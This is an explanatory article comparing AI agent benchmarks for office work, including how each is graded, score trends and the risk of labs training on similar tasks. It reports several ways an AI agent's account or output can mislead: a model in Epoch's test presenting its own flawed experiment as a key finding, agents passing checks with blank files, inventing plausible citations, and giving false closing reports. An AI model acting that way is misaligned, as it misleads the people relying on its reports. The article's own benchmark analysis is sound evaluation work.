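Many of Neon's remaining failures also seem to be near misses. If its runs for Zapier and Artificial Analysis went about equally well, 56 of its 79 points came from the 370 tasks it finished. The other 23 came from tasks it left unfinished without breaking a guardrail. There can be at most about 190 of those, so it must have met at least 79% of their objectives on average.

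An attempt costs about as much as it did in April, but a completed task costs far less. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $1.80 per attempt in April, or $18 per completed task. Neon costs $1.69 per attempt, or $3 per completed task. The second-place entry costs $0.88 per attempt and completes 54.34% of tasks, so each completed task costs $1.62. It would be the better buy for most companies, since it completes only 13 fewer tasks than Neon for about half the money.

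### The leaders in each business area

As of early December, Google's models have the best strict pass rate in five of the six areas on Zapier's leaderboard. The task counts for the six areas, worked out from the percentages, add up to 657.

| Area | Tasks | Leader and effort | Strict pass rate | Next model | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 100 | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 64.0% |
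| Operations | 100 | Gemini 4 Neon (low) | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 68.0% |
| Finance | 120 | Gemini 4 Neon (medium) | 65.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 60.0% |
| Sales | 117 | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 59.0% | Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 58.1% |
| Support | 100 | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 45.0% |
| Human resources | 120 | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 43.3% | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 39.2% |

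The leads in sales and support are one task each, and Neon and Carbon tie in operations. The largest lead, in finance, is only six tasks.

Zapier also uses each model's best-scoring effort level in each area, which helps models with more levels. A Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog lists four levels for Neon and three for Carbon. Neon did best at xhigh in sales and marketing, at medium in finance and at low in operations. Low effort shouldn't have won in operations if extra thinking reliably helped, so some of these results are probably the luckiest of several runs.

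A company would gain little by choosing a different model for each department. The leaders in the six departments together completed 381 tasks, or 58%, only 11 more than Neon did alone, and part of that difference is luck.

Finance has improved the most among the areas with known April figures. In April, the best model completed 8.3% of finance tasks, according to Mostly Serious, and Neon now completes 65%. The best rate rose from 18% to 68% in marketing and from 10% to 46% in support. Five points of the finance gain came with Neon's release, as Carbon had completed 60% on Zapier's earlier leaderboard. Neon did not change the best results in support or operations.

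The low strict rate in support is odd, because support was one of the two areas where agents completed the most objectives in July. Perhaps agents get most of a support task right but tend to fail some part of it, for example because these tasks contain more guardrails or one objective that agents often miss. Some support tasks could also be faulty. Strict results for each area, shown alongside Objectives Completed and violations, would help distinguish these explanations.

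### Can April's 9.9% be compared with December's 56%?

The 9.9% from April is a strict pass rate on private tasks, so it is comparable to Zapier's 56.32% but not to Artificial Analysis's 79.3%. Even the first comparison is approximate, because Zapier changed the benchmark between the two results.

Shepard and Salimans didn't give a version number in April, though they promised to version major changes. Artificial Analysis didn't give one at the July launch either. By September it was using version 1.0.6, the same version as Zapier's current leaderboard.

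Neither Zapier's leaderboard nor Artificial Analysis's methodology lists what changed between versions. By the usual software convention, the last of the three numbers goes up with each round of small fixes. If Zapier follows that convention, version 1.0.6 is the original benchmark after six rounds of small fixes, with no major redesign.

The private set may also have stayed the same size. A score of 9.9% fits 65 of 657 tasks, and the 8.3% in finance fits 10 of 120. This is weak evidence, since other totals would fit too. Zapier could also have replaced individual tasks without changing the total.

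Repairs to impossible tasks can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if a fifth of the tasks had been impossible in April and Zapier had since repaired them all, Opus 4.7 would probably complete only about 12% of the tasks. Relaxing a check that many agents failed, such as one for an exact date format, could have had a larger effect. Running Opus 4.7 again on version 1.0.6 would measure the combined effect of the changes.

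Artificial Analysis used version 1.0.6 for its September results, and its methodology still specifies that version. The later increase, from Astra's 68.5% to Neon's 79.3%, therefore can't come from a new version of the tasks, though some of the increase between July and September could have come from one.

### Its place in the Intelligence Index

In September, AutomationBench-AA replaced a test called τ³-Banking in the Intelligence Index. In τ³-Banking, an agent handles customer support for a financial company and has to find the rules in a large collection of documents.

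Artificial Analysis chose the new test for its "broader business workflows across applications". In April, Shepard and Salimans had drawn the same contrast with τ³-Banking, whose tasks each stay within a single application. Artificial Analysis also said that its September changes would bring the index closer to real-world problem solving, add private tests and reduce saturation, where the best models score too high for a test to distinguish between them.

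In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of the index that comes from private tests to 40%, explaining that held-out data makes it harder for labs to game the evaluations. AutomationBench-AA raised that share slightly later in the month, and version 5 raised it to 60% in October.

Version 5 of the index dropped three tests, including GDPval-AA, another test of office work, but kept AutomationBench-AA's weight at 5%. AutomationBench-AA is now part of the Knowledge Work category, which makes up a quarter of the index. The rest of the category is AA-Briefcase (15%), with tasks from projects that last several weeks, and GDP.pdf (5%), with questions about long professional documents.

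The test makes up only 5% of the index, so it has little influence on a model's overall rank. The rise from 48.6% to 79.3% adds about 1.5 points to the index. If a lab trained its model specifically for AutomationBench and raised its score by 10 points, the model would gain half a point on the index, which gives labs only a weak reason to do it. Labs may care more about the AutomationBench leaderboards, which customers can consult directly if they want to automate office work.

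### Gemini 4 Argon: first here, sixth overall

In October, Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA with 78% but scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58.

A gap like this isn't good evidence that Google trained Argon on tasks resembling Zapier's. The other 95% of the index covers very different abilities, such as solving research-level physics problems, writing code that a project's maintainers would accept, and recalling facts. Models normally do better on some tests than others. Six different models led the nine tests in version 5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, with an overall index score of 46.

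Similarly, GLM-5.3 was only about six points behind the leader on AutomationBench-AA in September, but when Artificial Analysis recalculated the index in October, GLM-5.3 scored 32 and was 26 points behind the leader.

Google's next models closed most of the gap. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon ranks third on the index, and the slide that Willison describes shows a score of 61. Google's best result on the index rose by 11 points within about a month, while its best Score on AutomationBench-AA rose by less than two. (Artificial Analysis regraded one of the physics tests in November, so the index scores aren't perfectly comparable.) Neon may have improved so little on Argon's Score because Argon had already done most of what the tasks allow.

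Google also did well on this benchmark before anyone could have trained on its public tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro effectively tied for first place in the results Zapier published when it released the benchmark in April.

In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash led AutomationBench-AA by almost 10 points. It also came first on AA-AnalystAgent, a private test with 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, where it got 60% of the questions right on all five attempts, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5. Leading both tests suggests that Google's models are good at finding and handling business data precisely, whether from training aimed at that skill or for some other reason. Practice on Zapier's tasks alone would be unlikely to produce the AA-AnalystAgent result.

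### How much could training on similar tasks help?

Zapier offers the benchmark's 600 public tasks for training, so a lab that trains on them breaks no rule. Developers can use the tasks for reinforcement learning, with the share of assertions passed as the reward, and Prime Intellect advertises that switching from testing a model to training it takes one command.

Training on similar work can greatly raise scores on the public tasks. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* compares the Accio Team's model, Occamy-1.0, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model it started from. In the first stage, about half of the 15,000 training examples came from a group that included short workflow-automation tasks, tool selection and customer-service conversations. Later stages used reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of office and computer tasks.

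| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, public tasks (strict) | 7.5% | 27.6% |
| τ³-Banking | 11.9% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 49.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL v4 (calling software tools) | 63.2% | 65.4% |

Occamy improved on all four tests, so it learned something general. But its scores on AutomationBench and τ³-Banking more than tripled, while the others rose by much less. Both tests require an agent to follow business rules over many steps, which is close to what the training covered. Occamy's low starting scores on these two tests also left more room to improve.

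Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model on tasks in AutomationBench's format and got an even larger gain. Neither team tested its model on the harder private tasks, where much of the gain might disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 45.5% of the public tasks in the Accio Team's test, but its published scores on the private tasks are 28.8% and 18.1%.

A lab can still prepare a model for the private leaderboard tasks by writing thousands of similar ones about duplicate customer records and outdated spreadsheets. Three researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compare this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). They say it sometimes happens with benchmarks in general, but they don't accuse any lab of doing it for AutomationBench.

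The most likely explanation for the rise is that labs trained their models on more work with software tools of many kinds, some of it similar to Zapier's tasks. One lab's special preparation can't account for the rise, because models from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Z.ai all passed the July record by September, as did Grok 4.6, with 66.7%. The published scores can't show how similar the training work was to Zapier's tasks, or which labs used similar work.

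A company with ordinary workflows in Gmail, Slack and Salesforce may have little reason to care whether agents improved in general or only at the kinds of tasks they practiced. An agent that has practiced on thousands of simulated sales databases may really be better at updating a real one. The distinction matters more if the company's work is unusual, because skills learned from familiar traps may not carry over to new ones.

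Zapier could investigate this by publishing each model's results on both the public and the private tasks. Every model should score lower on the private tasks, but if one dropped much further than others of similar ability, familiarity with the public tasks probably raised its public score. A new set of private tasks with different kinds of traps would be a stronger test, because it could also show whether models had only learned the difficulties that the two current sets share. Shepard and Salimans have said that later versions could cover the reasoning gaps that remain once models overcome the current ones.

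## Other workplace tests, graded by code, by models and by people

AutomationBench-AA only covers office work that ends in a changed record or a sent message. A lot of office work ends in a slide deck, a financial model or a research plan, and code can't grade most of that. Other recent tests cover such work and use judge models or people to grade it. Another test, launched in the same week as AutomationBench-AA, uses code for grading.

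### EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, where every check must pass

Artificial Analysis released its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* leaderboard on July 8, 2026, two days after AutomationBench-AA. ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT and HR departments, built the underlying test with the AI institute Mila and the Université de Montréal.

The agent works in one or more of eight areas, including human resources, customer service, email and IT service management (dealing with faults in a company's computer systems). The simulated company has 164 database tables and 512 tools to read and change them. When the agent stops, SQL database queries check the data. A task counts as completed only if every check passes, as on Zapier's own leaderboard. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 1,117 tasks three times, so luck matters less than on AutomationBench-AA. But the tasks are public, so a lab could train on them.

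In a sample task, the agent prepares for an external audit. The user tells it to:

- create a copy-protected Google Drive folder and star it
- put four documents in the folder, including financial records that show revenue of $47.2 million
- let two outside auditors view the folder until February 28
- mark two IT incidents as resolved, but not closed
- delete an obsolete budget report

Claude Opus 4.8 did all this in four turns and 12 tool calls.

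Artificial Analysis describes five checks on the result, which confirm that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists and holds exactly four files, and that the auditors have permission to view it. An agent that marks the incidents closed instead of resolved, or puts a fifth file in the folder, scores zero. But by this description, an agent could pass after filling the folder with four blank files and leaving the old budget report where it was.

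These were the launch scores, next to the same models' July scores on AutomationBench-AA:

| Model | EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA (all checks passed) | AutomationBench-AA (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 51% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 47% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 44% | 48.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 43% | 27.8% |

With 1,117 tasks, the standard error of a score is at most 1.5 points, so Fable and Gemini are tied. Fable's seven-point lead over Opus is too large to be chance, though the two tied on AutomationBench-AA. The all-or-nothing scoring could be part of the reason, since Opus may do as much of the work as Fable but finish fewer tasks. GLM-5.2 also comes much closer to the leaders here than on AutomationBench-AA. The scoring is less likely to explain that, because an all-or-nothing rule usually hurts weaker models more.

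Fable passed 79% of the individual checks. With five independent checks per task, it would pass only 31% of tasks, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks, as they probably do on AutomationBench.

Agents did worst in human resources (26%) and IT service management (28%), and best in email (58%). Human resources is also the lowest-scoring area on Zapier's current leaderboard. Because the two companies used different tasks and got the same result, it is less likely that Zapier's HR tasks are broken. Price had little to do with success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 40% for about a cent per task, while Fable cost $0.93.

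### GDPval-AA compares two documents at a time

Suppose the task is to write a memo advising a board whether to close a factory. Code can check that the memo exists and contains the right cost figure, but not whether the advice follows from the figures or whether a director could understand it. Two excellent memos might have hardly a sentence in common, so a list of required phrases would fail good memos and pass bad ones that included the phrases.

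Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* tests agents on 220 workplace tasks from 44 occupations, which OpenAI developed with professionals in those fields. Agents can use a command line and a web browser, and they submit documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets.

Grading is by pairwise comparison. A judge gets two models' submissions for the same task, without the models' names, and picks the better one. This is easier than marking each submission out of 100, because the judge doesn't have to decide what quality of work each mark represents.

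Thousands of such verdicts then have to become a ranking. Artificial Analysis uses Elo ratings, which chess players use too. A model's rating goes up when it wins and down when it loses, and by more if the result is a surprise. On the usual scale, the chance that a model beats one rated d points lower is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Only differences in points matter, so Artificial Analysis anchors the current version of the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

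Elo ratings are limited because they only compare models with one another. If every memo is too poor to send to a board, the model with the least poor memos still gets the top rating. A score of 79.3% on AutomationBench-AA at least gives some idea of how much work is left to do.

GDPval's tasks are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* estimates that each one takes a professional about a day, but notes that the tasks are self-contained and have no messy environment to search. In AutomationBench, by contrast, the environment is messy and the final product is very simple.

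### AA-Briefcase adds a rubric

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for a single submission, such as "the model uses the revised sales forecast". It is much like Zapier's list of assertions, except that a judge model decides whether each criterion is met. The judge can therefore accept an answer in any wording.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) presented a test graded with both rubrics and pairwise comparison. Professionals from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing its 91 private tasks, which are spread across four projects lasting several weeks each. The agent has to find what it needs among company files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict one another. It then produces work such as board presentations and financial models.

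Judge models grade each submission against its rubric. They also compare it with another model's submission, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis then turns the rubric marks into imaginary matches between models and fits one Elo rating to all three results.

The latest version also allows for judges who choose badly. If the ratings imply that submission A should win with probability p, the formula expects a judge to choose A with probability

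q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

where q is the estimated reliability of that kind of verdict. If p is 80% and q is 90%, A should get the verdict 74% of the time. If q were 50%, the judges would be tossing coins, and their verdicts would have no effect on the ratings.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating when the test was launched in June, but it met every rubric criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Weaker models tended to miss files or hand in unusable work, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement, sometimes one buried in the source files. The stronger models' mistakes resemble the skipped items and missed rules on AutomationBench.

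The two tests gave very different results for Google's models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was six points behind Fable on AutomationBench-AA in July, but about 720 Elo points behind on AA-Briefcase, which on the usual scale means losing 98% of comparisons. This may be partly because Google's models rarely looked at their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro viewed an image of its work about once in ten tasks, while Fable did so 21 times per task. In mid-2026, the AutomationBench-AA ranking would have badly misled a company that wanted polished reports.

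Fable's work on AA-Briefcase was expensive, at more than $31 per task. On AutomationBench-AA, no model cost more than about $1.50 at launch.

### How far to trust a judge model

RAND, a policy research institute, found that a language model with a single rubric sometimes graded at least as accurately as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That is encouraging, although matching a non-expert is a modest standard for grading a legal memo or a financial model. RAND also found that splitting up the criteria tended to make the grading worse. AA-Briefcase splits up its criteria, but they are meant to be plain yes-or-no questions, so splitting them may harm the grading less.

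Models used as judges may favor work that resembles their own. To limit this, Artificial Analysis uses panels with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On AA-Briefcase, one judge from the panel decides each rubric criterion alone, and the same judge always handles the same criterion. Favoritism should roughly cancel out among the three labs' models, but Chinese models have no judge from their own family, so they could still be at a disadvantage.

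AA-Briefcase's rubric judge also can't see the source files that a submission cites, so it is instructed to accept citations that are specific and well formed. An agent could therefore get credit for inventing a plausible page number, unless another criterion covers the fact in question.

According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, human graders of GDPval submissions agreed with each other on which of two was better only 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So when a judge model and a person disagree about a slide deck, the judge model isn't necessarily wrong.

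### Epoch AI's tasks, held to the standard for staff

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

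Epoch graded the work with a rubric of the criteria it would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Hong and colleagues say that 65% is a failure. They would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. Astra's results show how much the grading matters. It scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, close to that 65%, but it finished 41.6% of Zapier's tasks with nothing wrong and none of Epoch's to an acceptable standard.

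A check on the final state would be unlikely to catch some of the mistakes. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Code that checked only whether the experiment had run and the write-up existed would have passed it. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but it produced a chart so crowded that readers couldn't easily get the point.

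The test has only eleven tasks, all from one research organization. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out work that AI can already do makes the average lower than it would be across a whole job.

The result has been the same with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

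In another test, the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators grade all the work. They compare the AI's version of a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, about twice the rate for Opus 4.8. The rates are low partly because many of the projects are visual, so they don't measure how much stricter human graders are than code.

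### What checking the final state does better

Code always gives the same data the same grade, so an agent's score changes between runs only when the agent does something different.

Ratings from judge models are harder to keep stable. The pairwise panel for AA-Briefcase must have changed since the first submissions in June, because it now includes Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out in September. Artificial Analysis also changed how it fits the ratings, which moved models' scores but mostly kept their order.

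The code checks cost almost nothing to run, however many models are tested. Using a judge model to grade a long financial model costs far less than paying an accountant, but every new submission adds to the cost. Cheap grading also makes it practical to use a test for training, where a model may need thousands of graded attempts.

And code has no taste. It can't prefer Claude's way of writing an email to Gemini's.

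### What it misses

The lack of taste in grading is also a weakness, since an agent would lose no points for a rude email on either AutomationBench or EnterpriseOps-Gym. Rudeness is a risk for companies. In the GDPval results discussed in Justified Posteriors, 2.7% of the AI's losses came from catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

Exact checks can reject good answers in other tests as well as Zapier's. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that expects "4" and marks "$4.00" wrong. OpenAI found a similar problem in coding tests, whose checks can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. Zapier can reduce such errors by telling the agent exactly what to write, but each such instruction makes the task less like an ordinary request from a colleague.

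Harm can also go unnoticed if nobody thought to write a check for it. In the audit task, an agent could give the auditors access to a second folder full of salaries, and none of the five checks as described would fail. A person reviewing the account might spot this, and so might a judge model with a record of everything the agent changed, because neither is limited to a fixed list of predicted harms.

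The code also doesn't penalize an agent for a false closing report. A judge model could catch one, but only if it could compare the report with the data. In Advani's tests, reading through the agent's work wasn't enough.

People also make mistakes when they write checks and rubrics, whether code, models or people apply them. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had begun auditing AI benchmarks. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported that, of four more benchmarks, one was sound and three were flawed. Epoch could not judge another four because too little about them had been published.

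### Do automatic checks make agents look more useful than they are?

The best evidence on this comes from software development, where tests written in code have been the usual way to grade AI for years. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these tests with human review.

METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a fairly recent model, and its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without changes.

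That result is weaker than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 submissions had also failed the tests. The reviewers' verdict differed from the test result for only four. All four lacked proper tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what it was supposed to. METR estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished.

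METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) is a larger and more convincing study. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by five AI models, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before and approved only 68% of them, which gives an idea of how much such decisions vary. Even after allowing for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI code that had passed the tests.

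The tests often accepted work that wasn't good enough, and almost all of their errors were of this kind. In a smaller sample of code that had failed the tests, METR found a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt, while a human developer would get comments and revise, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well over a year old.

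METR suspects that the same thing happens on other benchmarks, and names GDPval-AA, which is graded by judge models. How far it applies to AutomationBench probably depends on the task. Code has to be readable and easy to change later, and tests don't measure that. A deal in Salesforce is either marked as won or it isn't, so a reviewer has less to object to. Emails and Slack messages are closer to the software case, because people have to read them. Zapier's checks look for exact text, so they may also reject more good work than the software tests did, which would make the scores too low.

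Zapier could check fairly cheaply whether its grades match the judgment of people who do this work. It could take 100 tasks that a leading agent passed and 100 that it failed, hide the grades, and ask experienced office managers which results they would accept.
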